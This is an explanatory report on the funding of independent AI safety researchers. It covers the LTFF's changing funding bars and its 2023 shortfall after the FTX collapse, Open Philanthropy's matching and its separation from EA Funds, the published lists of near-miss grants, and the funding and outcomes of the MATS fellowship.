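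The criticism became sharper in 2024. Some critics argued that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone whose statements might embarrass its main donor, and that many of the people who had shaped the field could no longer get its money. One said they would be very surprised if Wentworth's work could get funding from it. They admitted that parts of this were speculation. Another participant gave a simpler explanation, that Open Philanthropy had two technical grantmakers and didn't fund much technical research by anybody.

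Staff replied that most outsiders' guesses about why they had declined a project were wrong. They often turned down work they considered good because another funder suited it better or they had other priorities at the time. They also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures in the previous year. Critics answered that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Staff disputed the figure but acknowledged that the other donors declined most of their recommendations.

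The staff were right that a refusal reveals little about the funder's opinion of a researcher, which agrees with what Bergal had said a year earlier. But this doesn't fully answer the complaint about dependence, because if only one funder can afford to support a project, a refusal stops it whether the funder lacked staff or judged the project weak.

Coefficient Giving has argued for a wider range of donors in AI safety. It says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. An independent researcher on a single small grant can't spread the risk across several donors. The LTFF was the obvious alternative, but it had relied on Open Philanthropy for part of its budget, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy was matching donations to it.

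In the comments on Mendel's post, a longtime critic gave a narrower explanation after three calls with Coefficient Giving. The critic had come to believe that it could support work on what the critic saw as the hard parts of alignment, but mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers understood the technical arguments for that work. The critic thought one more grantmaker who understood them could roughly double the money going to really well-chosen projects.

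Mendel's colleague partly confirmed this without accepting the critic's view of which research mattered. The colleague wrote that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less effective grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas less well. Mendel could attract better proposals, evaluate them faster and defend them with more confidence. The expertise of a few people thus affected which kinds of research the field's largest funder could support.

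The critic had sent the funder a list of about ten people who might make good grantmakers. Many didn't want to give up research or their other roles, but would have been interested in giving out part of the funder's money as well. The LTFF had used part-time experts in much the same way.

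## The 2023 shortage of money and the higher bar

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, independent researchers lost one source of money and faced more competition for the rest. FTX's leaders had financed the FTX Foundation, which had quickly become a major funder of work on the long-term future. The foundation's Future Fund had also let outsiders choose some of its grants. In a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Joel Becker wrote that the last rumour he had heard put the number of these outsiders between 100 and 200. Even if there were half as many, a well-connected researcher could have asked dozens of them for money.

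Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it now had to consider many of the projects that FTX's foundation would have paid for. Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism while it worked out how far to raise its funding bar. His other reasons were that Open Philanthropy had less capital than a year earlier, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and that the community it funded had been growing.

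The pause didn't formally single out individuals. Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear the new bar, which Karnofsky thought especially likely for small grants. Its calls for applications stayed open, but staff stopped evaluating most new applications, so many people who applied that month had to wait.

One reader thought Open Philanthropy should spend much more for the next year or so. Another pointed out that the projects and people were the same as before, so each remaining dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. That reader still accepted that the funding bar had to rise somewhat. A third suggested three-month exit grants for the weaker projects FTX had funded, because funding them for years might be a poor use of money.

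The pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky explained the new bar in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on 30 January 2023. Staff had ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months in tiers, along with some made by FTX's funders. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, the capital would last 20 years if they spent about 8% of the initial amount each year, or 50 years if they spent about 5.5%.

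Open Philanthropy decided to fund anything at least as good as the fourth tier, and fifth-tier projects under some conditions, such as when a grant would not take too long to investigate. The time condition could help or hurt individuals, since a small grant takes few hours to investigate in total but many per dollar. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have met the stricter test, and about 70% the looser one. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single figure and denied that the other 45% had gone to bad grants.

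He expected spending on these causes to stay level or rise. The bar went up because more good projects were competing for the money. In its review of 2022, Open Philanthropy reported that its open calls had found hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects. This suggests that it had not lost confidence in individuals, though many of the recipients may have been students or people changing careers.

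### Two rises and a hold

The LTFF raised its bar twice. After November 2022, it increased the average score an application needed from 2.0 to 2.5. Fund manager Linchuan Zhang wrote that Bergal had estimated this bar by looking at funding gaps and available money across the field (Linch 2023). The fund estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

The second rise, to 2.9, came in the summer of 2023, when the fund was running out of cash. At the start of July it had just under $1 million in reserve, about as much as it had spent each month that spring.

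The first rise returned the threshold to 2.5, the level the fund had used in December 2020, when Gleave and his colleagues were arguing over independent research. The table shows how two applicants with average scores of 2.2 and 2.7 would have fared.

| Period | Score needed | Applicant with 2.2 | Applicant with 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2.5 | Refused | Funded |
| Just before November 2022 | 2.0 | Funded | Funded |
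| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Refused | Funded |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Refused | Refused or put on hold |

This assumes that managers scored consistently, which is doubtful because most of the 2020 committee had left by 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund also acknowledged that managers scored carefully only near the threshold. When the threshold was 2.5, they had little reason to decide whether a clearly good enough application deserved 2.8 or 3.0, but in August that difference could determine whether the applicant got a grant.

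The managers also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above the bar. Bergal called the hold temporary and expected to make several of the grants after the fundraising. In Zhang's question session, a manager described holding grants that were above the old bar but below the new one, so the hold and the second rise in the bar were probably much the same thing. If the held grants were of average size, the hold cut spending from about $1 million a month to about $600,000.

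The fund could also have given smaller grants to more people, as a volunteer organizer suggested in a comment on an EA Funds announcement. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds and was its only full-time employee, replied that managers did adjust budgets but didn't want to leave grantees with a bad deal that they felt unable to refuse. The organizer answered that they would much rather receive 30% of a requested budget than nothing. A partial grant is harder on a researcher who needs it for rent than on a project, which can often be scaled down.

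The shortage also made the LTFF stricter than Open Philanthropy. In 2021 and 2022 the fund had tried to keep its bar close to Open Philanthropy's. One manager said in Zhang's thread that the two bars had since diverged, especially after June 2023, and expected the LTFF's weakest grants to be noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's. The manager thought the bars would be similar again by about October if fundraising went well.

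A researcher whom the LTFF refused in August might therefore have been good enough for Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked and couldn't afford, and the two funders were still working out how to share applications without creating that obligation. Bergal's job at Open Philanthropy helped less than outsiders might have assumed.

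### The August budget

Parikh and Zhang published the LTFF's budget on 29 August 2023. The fund wanted to give away $1 million a month for six months, and Parikh and Zhang thought its donors should also pay $200,000 towards running EA Funds, for a total of $6.2 million. Based on past trends, Parikh expected individuals to give about $0.7 million. Open Philanthropy had promised to add $2 for every $1 they gave, which would raise this to $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million.

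Another $1.37 million from donors would have closed the gap if Open Philanthropy had matched every donation, but it capped its contribution to the fund at $3.5 million. Matching the donations already expected would use $1.4 million of that, leaving $2.1 million, enough to match the next $1.05 million. Donors had to cover the rest of the gap without matching.

| | Donors | Open Philanthropy | Total |
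|---|---|---|---|
| Donations already expected | $0.70 million | $1.40 million | $2.10 million |
| Extra donations, matched | $1.05 million | $2.10 million | $3.15 million |
| Extra donations, unmatched | $0.95 million | $0 | $0.95 million |
| Total | $2.70 million | $3.50 million | $6.20 million |

The fund therefore needed another $2 million from donors. Earlier in August, EA Funds had asked for only $1.27 million extra. It had left out the running costs and seems to have overlooked the cap, since matching all the donations in its estimate would have cost Open Philanthropy about $4 million.

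Linch thought donations were low mainly because FTX had collapsed, which had also left other organizations short of money and looking for donors. The fall in technology shares and cryptocurrencies had probably made donors poorer too.

By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which came to about $3.3 million with matching. The fund could therefore spend about $550,000 a month for six months, a little over half its target. Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for that period, but he thought it could still make good use of more.

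The LTFF's cash crisis was severe but fairly short. On 21 December, a representative of EA Funds reported that the fund had received the full $3.5 million match. Donors must have given at least $1.75 million to earn it, so the appeal brought in at least $5.25 million, about 85% of what the fund wanted. Its sister fund for effective altruism projects had received only $1.3 million of an identical match.

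### Why Open Philanthropy switched to matching

Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022. Linch explained that while Open Philanthropy gave fixed grants, it could respond to an extra dollar from another donor by giving a dollar less and spending it on its other projects, so the donor would in effect have paid for those projects. With matching, a donation to the LTFF brought the fund more money from Open Philanthropy.

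Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, explained the match in the EA Funds announcement. It was meant to give more influence to people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and thought well of them. She said the funds had reasonable processes but warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage grantmakers who might notice what it had missed, but it also wanted to save money for the projects it thought best.

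Zabel excluded very large donors from the match because she didn't want the funds to become more dependent on them. She added that without the match, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the money on its other grants for the long-term future. The value of a matched donation therefore depended on the donor's opinion of those grants. A donor who thought those grants were worthless got $3 of good for each dollar, while the match added nothing for a donor who thought they were as good as the LTFF's.

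The match was part of a wider separation between EA Funds and Open Philanthropy. Until then, the chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund had both worked at Open Philanthropy under Zabel, who also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met Parikh regularly to advise him. Both chairs would step down, and Parikh would take advice from a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy.

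Parikh wrote in the EA Funds announcement that he and Open Philanthropy had both become keener on a clearly independent grantmaker after the FTX Future Fund closed, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had first proposed the steps. He wanted small projects to rely less on one funder, people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and EA Funds to be able to pursue work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Zabel hoped the funds would come to depend less on Open Philanthropy's judgment of them while they looked for other supporters. Linch added that Open Philanthropy was partly trying to protect its reputation.

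The funds also had a reputation problem. A longtime donor commented that the LTFF and its sister fund had seemed to be a "slush fund" that Open Philanthropy and the charity housing the two funds could hand out to their friends. The donor later conceded that this might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF.

Parikh did not plan to deliberately oppose Open Philanthropy's views, though he expected to decide some cases differently. Neither he nor Zabel linked the separation to a new opinion of independent researchers. The separation affected those researchers mainly through the fund's budget, which now depended more directly on how much individual donors gave each half-year.

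### What the acceptance rates can show

The share of applications that the LTFF funded rose and then fell.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| 2023 | about 911 | about 196 | 22% |

The changes are consistent with how the funding bar moved. It was 2.5 in 2020 and 2.0 for much of the year ending in March 2023, then rose to 2.5 and later to 2.9. But the last two periods overlap by about three months, and each includes time under two different bars.

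The fund also reported an acceptance rate of 54% for late 2021, but that figure excludes desk rejections, the applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation. The fund received about 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, or about 210 in total. If its 34 grants came from those six months, it funded about 16% of applications, the same share as in 2020.

Zhang took the 2023 figures quickly from a database and warned against reading much into them. They include people who withdrew among the applicants but not among the grantees, and some of those people probably withdrew because another funder had paid them. The figures also include applications that the fund referred elsewhere and a growing number with no connection to its work.

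Suppose 30 of 100 applications clear the bar. If the same 100 arrive the next year along with 50 hopeless ones, the acceptance rate falls from 30% to 20%, although a good applicant's chances have not changed. Better applications raise the rate. The Long-Term Future Fund thought the quality of its applications had risen in 2023, so at an unchanged bar it would have accepted a larger share.

Acceptance rates are even less useful for comparing funders. Zhang recalled that the FTX Future Fund accepted about 4% of its applications in 2022, but he thought its bar was substantially lower than the LTFF's in 2023.

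The Long-Term Future Fund estimated that, with the applications it was receiving in 2023, a funding bar of 2.5 would cost about $5 million over six months and a bar of 2.0 about $7.5 million. Its bar was 2.0 before November 2022, but it had never spent that much in six months because it received too few good applications. Even if donations had held up, the fund would have had to raise its bar or find more money.

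### Waiting and silence

Bergal thought the collapse of FTX had made the fund's delays worse. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she wrote that it had brought more applications and made each decision harder, because mistakes mattered more when the field had less money. It had also left at least one manager overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. She apologized to the applicants hurt by the delays. On its application form, the fund now warned that it might miss applicants' deadlines and encouraged people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well.

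Lack of money slowed the fund further. A manager said in Zhang's thread that holding grants until donations arrived and referring applicants to other funders took time. The manager was also putting fundraising ahead of quick replies. A second manager thought borderline decisions were taking longer because the applications near the higher bar were better.

Some applicants didn't know their applications might be on hold. One had applied at the end of April and emailed twice in four months without a reply. A manager apologized for missing the emails and said the applicant should now have an explanation.

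Another applicant commented on the EA Funds announcement that their experience with EA Funds was "a significant part of my decision to shut down AI Safety Support", an organization that helped people enter the field. The applicant respected the managers' hard and often thankless work, and did not say what had gone wrong. A different commenter, alarmed by the size of the budget, was leaning towards working on AI safety for only a few hours a week and looking for a well-paid job so they could donate.

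The EA Funds application form still promised an answer within eight weeks. In Zhang's thread, a critic complained that applicants could wait weeks longer, send several emails and still not know what was happening, and that the fund couldn't "get it together on a basic level". One manager thought this was very fair and admitted to often feeling the same way while working for the fund. Another thought it was unfair to judge the fund during a shock, when applications had risen about fivefold within a year or two.

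Parikh agreed that the fund should give applicants more accurate expectations, but he was not convinced that other funders in the field were faster. Another participant, who had raised money for conventional nonprofits, guessed that an average wait of two months was shorter than the wait at 80% of institutional funders. That comparison is less reassuring for individual researchers, who may have no income between grants, whereas an organization can often pay its staff from reserves while it waits.

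### The reasons managers gave for refusals

The managers publicly blamed these refusals on a lack of money, not on a lower opinion of independent research. In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund described the fictional examples in a list as the most promising applications it had turned down "due to insufficient funding". Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications, said in Linch's appeal that he wanted to fund a third to half of them. He thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million.

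Habryka considered the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because MATS participants were asking for money to continue their research. He was raising money, which gave him a reason to praise the people he couldn't afford to fund, but his praise is more credible because he also told readers that he had reservations about the LTFF and was unsure whether donations beyond about $2 million would be worthwhile.

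The managers' choices also support their explanation. They decided to give nearly all of their limited money to alignment, and one of them said in Zhang's thread that nobody had objected. The shortage hurt biosecurity and other subjects more. In examples it published for donors, the Long-Term Future Fund listed a year of independent research by a strongly recommended computer scientist among the few projects it would still support with only $100,000 to spend.

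The fund had also approved $220,000 for a year of Alex Turner's research, compared with the $30,000 it gave him in 2019, but had not yet paid it that summer. Habryka still strongly disagreed with Turner's choice of research direction, but he thought the fund's recent grants to Turner were probably among its best in years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected. The shortage made Habryka wonder whether the fund should pay everyone less, even if that meant losing talented people.

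Linch and Parikh also raised a broader doubt, warning donors that small grants might subsidize "a culture and community of grantseekers" who could do more good in technology, policy or universities. They offered this as a reason someone might give elsewhere, and did not say that they believed it or had refused anyone because of it. They considered the problem structural, so they did not expect to solve it.

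The worry about people working without guidance also remained. When someone asked in Zhang's thread about junior applicants who wanted to do independent AI governance research, one manager counted access to good mentors in their favour and thought that those without mentors were more likely to become "directionless and/or depressed". Gleave and Eth had expressed similar concerns when the fund had plenty of money.

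An old doubt like this can lead to more rejections when the bar rises. Suppose a manager would give a project 3.0 if the applicant had a mentor and 2.7 if not. The applicant gets a grant either way if the bar is 2.5, but needs a mentor if it is 2.9, even though the manager's view of solitary work has not changed. The shortage alone could therefore have hurt independent researchers more than others. The fund did not publish the scores that would show whether this happened, and it generally gave rejected applicants no feedback, so few of them could have known whether they would have received a grant with a mentor.

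## Grants the fund narrowly accepted or refused, 2023 to 2024

The LTFF kept its scores private, but in August 2023, November 2023 and November 2024 it published lists of grants close to its funding bar to show donors what more money would fund. These lists also come closest to a public test of whether working alone counted against an applicant, although all 39 grants in them are fictional.

### How the managers made the lists

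The Long-Term Future Fund's August list described 20 invented grants at five levels of funding, from $100,000 to $10 million over six months. To make it, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down to find the lowest score each budget could fund. He and Zhang picked some applications at random from each resulting range, and Zhang altered and blended the details. The fund warned that the final order probably didn't match any single manager's views.

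By November 2023 the fund knew better how much it could spend each month, so it could describe its marginal grants more precisely. EA Funds listed ten narrow refusals, worth $467,000 in total, and based each on one to three real applications from the previous three months. Parikh stressed that these were among the most promising applications the fund had refused.

The November 2024 list has nine proposed grants from the previous six months. The fund narrowly accepted some and narrowly refused others, but the list doesn't show which. EA Funds invented details in the list, including the names of places and publishers.

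### One application at five budgets

One applicant in the August list asked for $85,000 to spend a year moving into agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. The applicant had a doctorate in computer science and had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety, which had not produced substantial results. The entry includes no mention of a university, employer or mentor.

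| Budget for six months | Funding bar | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | Refuse |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Refuse |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Refuse |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | Fund |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Fund |

An applicant in this position would have scored between 2.0 and 2.5. The bar falls from 2.5 to 2.0 as the budget rises from $5 million to $7.5 million, so if it falls evenly, each extra $500,000 lowers it by 0.1. An applicant who scored 2.3 would get a grant once the fund had about $6 million. A donor who gave $85,000 to a fund with $5 million would not be paying for this applicant, because about $1 million of higher-scoring applications would come first.

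The Long-Term Future Fund did not explicitly say why the application ranked low, but the only weakness in the description is the disappointing earlier grant.

### Applicants with and without a host

The table compares this applicant with others in the August list who wanted to do or move into AI safety research. The first column gives the smallest budget, out of the five, at which the fund would support each applicant.

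| Budget | Applicant | Host or mentor | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Highly recommended, doctorate in theoretical computer science | None mentioned | $55,000 for a year |
| $100,000 | Senior contractor | Leading AI safety institution | $40,000 for four months |
| $1 million | Doctorate in machine learning | None mentioned | $120,000 for a year |
| $1 million | Physics doctoral student changing field | None mentioned in AI safety | $7,500 for four months |
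| $5 million | Recent master's graduate in machine learning | Senior researcher | $75,000 for nine months |
| $5 million | Doctorate in cybersecurity | None mentioned | $50 an hour |
| $7.5 million | Doctorate in computer science, weak results from earlier grant | None mentioned | $85,000 for a year |
| $10 million | Junior software engineer | Notable research institution | $40,000 for six months |

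The applicants' experience explains their ranking much better than their affiliation does. Those who asked for $55,000 and $120,000 to work without a host rank above a master's graduate who would collaborate with a senior researcher. The junior engineer ranks last despite a place at a notable institution.

Managers had scored carefully only around the bar, which was 2.5 for most of the period, so applicants near that score are more informative than the order of the highest-scoring applicants. With $5 million, the fund would support both the master's graduate with a senior collaborator and the cybersecurity researcher with no host, but not the person moving into agent foundations. This result could have come from a manager who valued mentors highly or from one who cared only about the failed earlier grant.

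A mentor's support was not always enough to win a grant. Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as someone who was finishing or had just finished a degree at a leading university and had an unremarkable proposal. The applicant might have a fairly prominent mentor who was excited about the project, while the fund's managers and some of its advisers were not. He thought the median application of this kind, with no other evidence for or against it, would score a little below 2.5. A stronger track record, unusual talent or more signs of dedication would improve his opinion, and evidence of deceit or reckless behaviour would lower it.

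Daniel Eth wrote in Zhang's question session in September 2023 that he thought this sort of grant was well below the fund's bar at the time. Over longer periods, though, he expected the field's marginal grant to be only slightly better than this sort. Like Bergal, he valued such grants mainly for the chance of finding a good researcher.

A reader of the August list asked whether the Long-Term Future Fund would be more likely to fund three people as a research group if each fell short of the bar alone. One manager, giving a personal opinion, thought this unlikely unless the group had better mentors or had shown that its members kept one another on track. The manager wrote that being an independent researcher "kinda sucks in a variety of ways", but did not think the fund was biased against independent researchers, and guessed that, if anything, its choices slightly favored them.

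The three lists give no evidence that the fund penalized applicants for having no affiliation. They don't rule it out either, since the independent researchers near the top may have needed unusually good records to get there. Detecting a small penalty would require comparing the scores of applicants who differed only in whether they had an affiliation.

### How a host could lower the price

A host could help an applicant by paying part of the cost, even if the managers gave no credit for affiliation. Several people's requests in the November lists can be compared by month.

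| List | Applicant | Work arrangement | Request | Cost per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Writer of well-received alignment posts | Independent | $130,000 for 12 months | $10,800 |
| 2023 | Researcher building lie detectors for language models | Independent | $50,000 for 9 months | $5,600 |
| 2023 | Doctoral student studying reward learning | University | $100,000 for 16 months | $6,300 |
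| 2024 | Published machine learning researcher | Independent | $60,000 for 6 months | $10,000 |
| 2024 | Three people building a test of goal-directed behaviour | Small group | $65,000 for 3 months | $7,200 |
| 2024 | Doctoral student studying AI predictability | University | $175,000 for 3 years | $4,900 |

Two of the three independent researchers asked for about $10,000 a month, much more than either doctoral student requested. Suppose the managers think a year of someone's research is worth at most $90,000 of the fund's money. If that person needs $120,000, the fund would pay $60,000 if a university covered the other half, but would refuse a request for the full amount from the same person working alone, even though it thinks equally well of the research.

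The 2024 list has two clear examples of cheaper arrangements, in which the fund did not need to cover a whole salary. One researcher asked for only $6,000 to work at weekends on replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs, because a full-time job in industry already covered their living costs. A doctoral student in biosecurity asked for $40,000 towards a year's tuition and living costs, and EA Funds noted that the project had other funding.

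In the table, a month of the published researcher's time cost more than a month of the 2024 doctoral student's. If the grants were about equally good value, the managers must have expected more from the researcher's month, but the difference in price may owe more to custom than to merit. In his session, Zhang described a normal policy of paying people 70% of what they could earn elsewhere, which would give some doctoral students far more than universities usually pay. Managers disagreed about whether to follow that policy or academic custom. Following custom could leave students with less than other grantees, even when the students' work was more valuable.

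### What the near misses had achieved

The November 2023 list shows that several apparent strengths were not enough by themselves to meet the fund's bar. It can't show what would have been enough, because all ten applicants just missed the bar.

The researcher building lie detectors had two workshop papers, one of which had placed in the top three of a competition at a leading machine learning conference. An earlier, smaller grant from the LTFF had been "fairly successful", but its results were not among the top 5% from the previous year's grantees. This comparison is the closest thing to a reason for a refusal in the list. EA Funds did not say that a second grant required top 5% results, which would be a severe requirement.

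Another returning grantee asked for $25,000 to continue studying how to make a chess-playing language model follow high-level priorities, such as playing less aggressively. A year's work on the first grant had produced a training dataset and some initial analysis. Counting the agent foundations applicant, three people in the 2023 lists sought more money after an earlier grant and fell below the bar. This fits the fund's higher standard for renewals, although a returning researcher could still meet it, as Turner did that year with a $220,000 grant.

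A clear plan and long experience did not always secure a grant either. One software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies asked for $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. He planned to study the internal workings of a Go-playing program, take technical courses and prepare for interviews. He had successfully changed careers before and had never asked for funding. The grant would have paid half his previous salary, so he had been earning about $200,000 a year if all the money was for pay. He asked for a smaller fraction of his salary than the 70% Zhang had described, but about four times as much per month as the physics student in the August list.

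The largest of the ten applicants' requests was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research. Part of the plan used singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. The plan also covered collective identity, the stability of an AI system's values and ways to make systems accept correction. Some of the money was for computing and the cost of living in an expensive area. The yearly rate was 30% above what Wentworth had received for open-ended work in 2021. The entry doesn't include a reason for the decision, but the managers may have found the plan too broad or thought the applicant's forum posts were weaker evidence than Wentworth's.

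The fund's managers refused $100,000 to a doctoral student who wanted to leave their original thesis topic and finish the degree with more work on alignment, including two papers on how structure develops inside a model during training. The student had a university place, a notable record in theoretical research and experience supervising relevant projects. The managers also refused $7,000 to a recent Cambridge master's graduate who wanted to finish a paper before starting a doctorate. She was cheap to fund, had a clear goal and had already taken part in research fellowships.

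The effect of references is harder to assess because few entries mention them, though the only August applicant described as highly recommended is in the top group. Zhang said that managers differed in how much weight they gave endorsements and past work when none of them personally believed in a project.

### Invented applicants as evidence

Combining real applications into a fictional one can remove the reason for a decision. Suppose one applicant has excellent references but a vague plan, and another has a clear plan but no references. The fictional applicant might have both excellent references and a clear plan, and readers would not understand why the fund refused.

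The entries also leave out much of what decides real cases. The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that it had said little about whether each invented applicant suited the project, although suitability strongly affected its real assessments. A grantmaker wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that most relevant projects fail because of personal factors or a poor match between person and project. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Zhang added that funders sometimes have sensitive private reasons for a refusal. For example, a short public description might make someone who had behaved badly towards colleagues look like an unlucky independent researcher.

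Another problem is the small number of examples. One reader calculated that 5% of the LTFF's grants were for about $2,000 or less and another 5% were for about $169,000 or more, so a few grants picked at random might be unusually small. The reader suggested making larger grants more likely to be picked, because donors care about what each dollar achieves. The person who replied accepted the point.

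A participant in Zhang's session wanted a public database of the applications that the fund would have supported with more money, ideally including their scores. Parikh asked whether fictional descriptions would be enough. The participant said no, because donors could fund real projects directly and the fund's endorsement would help them choose. Such a database would also have allowed a much better comparison of people with and without hosts, but applicants might not have wanted their refusals made public.

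Reports on real grants leave out refusals, and some successful applicants want privacy too. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 25 grantees over eleven months who asked for anonymity and 13 who wanted no public report. These 38 grantees received about $1.3 million in total.

### Readers' objections

Some potential applicants found the lists discouraging. After reading the August examples, one person leaned towards thinking "it's a bad idea to fund me" and considered earning money to donate instead. Another reader welcomed the information because people might otherwise move house or make other big decisions without knowing their chances of getting a grant.

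When Parikh published the November 2023 list, he also worried that it might discourage applicants, but he thought it was better to be transparent. A reader suggested including grants just above the bar. The reply was that those looked much like the refusals, with no sharp drop in quality at the bar. The reader answered that people near the bar needed to see exactly this, since much stronger applicants were more likely to be confident enough to apply anyway. Someone else thought most people judged their own chances poorly.

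Another participant usually advised people to apply without worrying about it. A manager agreed that applicants should basically ignore the cost to the fund of evaluating them, and said that more applications led to better decisions and raised the average quality of the grants. This advice is sound for someone who has time to apply, but it doesn't much help a researcher who needs to know by a certain date whether they can pay the rent.

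Zhang was more cautious when someone asked what he would tell newcomers after a rejection. He doubted that they should give his opinion much weight, and said the fund had probably made many mistakes and would make more. He wrote that people who were still excited about a project could continue in their own time or look for other funding. A full-time independent researcher would usually have to find a job before continuing in their own time.

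Readers also asked whether the fund could offer smaller grants to applicants it would otherwise refuse. If someone accepts 80% of the requested amount and does the same work, the fund gets 25% more work per dollar. EA Funds replied that managers made such offers fairly regularly, but that a 20% cut was often unattractive given applicants' other options. For example, an engineer who has already offered to work for half pay can't accept much less.

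One person proposed a data science competition to predict which applications would succeed, so that applicants could revise theirs until they looked promising. A manager thought this was excessive for a fund that had accepted fewer than a thousand applications, and worried that people would learn to write applications that were predicted to succeed instead of improving their projects.

EA Funds introduced the examples on its 2024 list as grants it had narrowly accepted or refused, but at the end described them as "at or just below" the bar. A reader wondered whether the fund had refused them all, and complained that it was hard to learn from the examples without knowing the decisions. Some of the grants were in fact above the bar. Applicants would have learned more about the bar from even one accepted and one refused independent researcher, identified as such, than from all nine descriptions.

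In a note to the November 2023 list, Parikh raised the possibility of the LTFF moving away from small projects altogether. He was seriously considering a study of how established organizations would use extra money, to help decide whether to fund them instead. He thought these organizations would take much less work to evaluate per dollar. A year later, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* still argued that the field needed a funder able to evaluate technical safety research by newer researchers outside major institutions.

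## The move to fellowships and host organizations

Newer researchers without an institution could apply for small grants or to a fellowship such as MATS, which places them with experienced mentors for several months, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS began in late 2021 as a collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), so early documents call it SERI MATS. Its fellows are hosted researchers, and its staff handle the administration for them.

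### From application to extension

Applicants for the summer 2026 MATS cohort filled in a general form, then took coding or work tests and had interviews, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Fellows work in "streams", each led by one or more mentors. Before 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's data, describes summer 2026 as the first cohort with a central review, for about 120 places with about 100 mentors. A central review makes it easier to hold everyone to the same standard, but a mistake in it may shut an applicant out of every stream. Previously, an applicant whom one stream turned down could still be accepted by another.

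The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes fellows working full-time on projects they develop with their mentors and gradually making more of the decisions themselves. In the summer of 2023, fellows also had to write a research plan explaining how AI might cause harm, how the project would help and what specific results they were aiming for, according to Longterm Wiki. Someone working alone can write the same plan but may have nobody to point out its flaws.

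MATS fellows who show strong potential can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which usually begins about two weeks after the main programme ends. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. Getting an extension was harder than this rate suggests, because applicants had already passed one selection, and fellows whose projects had gone badly may not have applied.

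For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offered a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. The stipend and computing budget alone come to $43,200, more than the LTFF's mean grant of about $35,000 in the year to March 2023. Housing, food and staff cost extra. Funding fellowships therefore doesn't necessarily save a funder money, though it may take less of the funder's time.

According to MATS, 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier recruitment post, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years. It said about 80% were working directly in AI safety or security, and estimated that around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. One of these start-ups is Theorem, which Mendel also presented as a success of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Both claims may be right, but adding them together would count Theorem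 twice.

These figures don't show how much difference the programme made. MATS chooses people who are already able and interested, so many would have found work in the field anyway. If 75 of every 100 fellows found such work and 50 would have done so without MATS, the programme brought in 25. The 50 is invented, as there is no public figure for it. MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 about what they thought the programme had done for them, but only 123 replied, and engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to the survey's analysis.

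### The money behind MATS

The LTFF was an early supporter, giving $316,000 for an eight-week version of the programme, about nine times its average grant. In the 2023 appeal for donations, Linch listed this among the fund's notable grants and wrote that the programme had since produced several full-time alignment researchers at established organizations. A smaller number had gone into independent research or started organizations.

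Open Philanthropy's funding for MATS began with $195,000, for what was then a two-month programme for students. By 2024 it was funding two cohorts at once, and the two grants in its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* total $3,382,029. A month earlier, it had recommended another $2,381,609 for the same cohorts through the charity AI Safety Support.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | Early programme |
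| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | General support for the programme |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| March 2025 | $2,321,550 | Extensions for the winter 2024–25 cohort |

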